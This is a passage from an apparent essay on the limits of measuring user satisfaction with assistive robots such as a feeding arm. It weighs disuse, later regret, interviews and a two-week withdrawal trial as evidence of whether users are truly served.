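Disuse is hard to fake, but it is a late sign of dissatisfaction because the user has already lost patience. It can also mean that someone has recovered enough to feed themselves. Continued use doesn't always mean the user is satisfied, either. Some people who borrowed Zafrani's exercise robot kept using it out of a sense of commitment, and a user whose carer now works fewer hours may have no other way to eat. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, 34 people reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as an assistant adapted to them over several sessions. But the researchers arranged those sessions, so the study can't show how many people would have kept using the assistant by choice.

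*Later regret* reflects consequences, but people can regret only what they know about. In the shopping study, buyers could return a product, but someone who turned down a suitable one because of bad advice never learned of the mistake. Similarly, a user won't regret missing the meals with friends that a feeding arm never made possible. If the robot has changed what someone wants, they may feel no regret, even though they would have objected before the change.

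*Interviews* can reveal disappointment that logs and ratings miss, as they did in Zafrani's trial. But people forget what the first weeks were like, and they may hold back criticism out of politeness to the researcher who brought the robot or for fear of losing it. An interviewer who doesn't work for the manufacturer could ask about particular meals from the log, and should also talk to people who have stopped using the arm.

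A user may do well on all four measures only because they no longer remember eating without the arm. A willing user could put the arm away for two weeks, eat as they did before, and then decide whether they want it back. Even that decision is not conclusive, since they may want the arm back only because they have lost the habit of managing without it.
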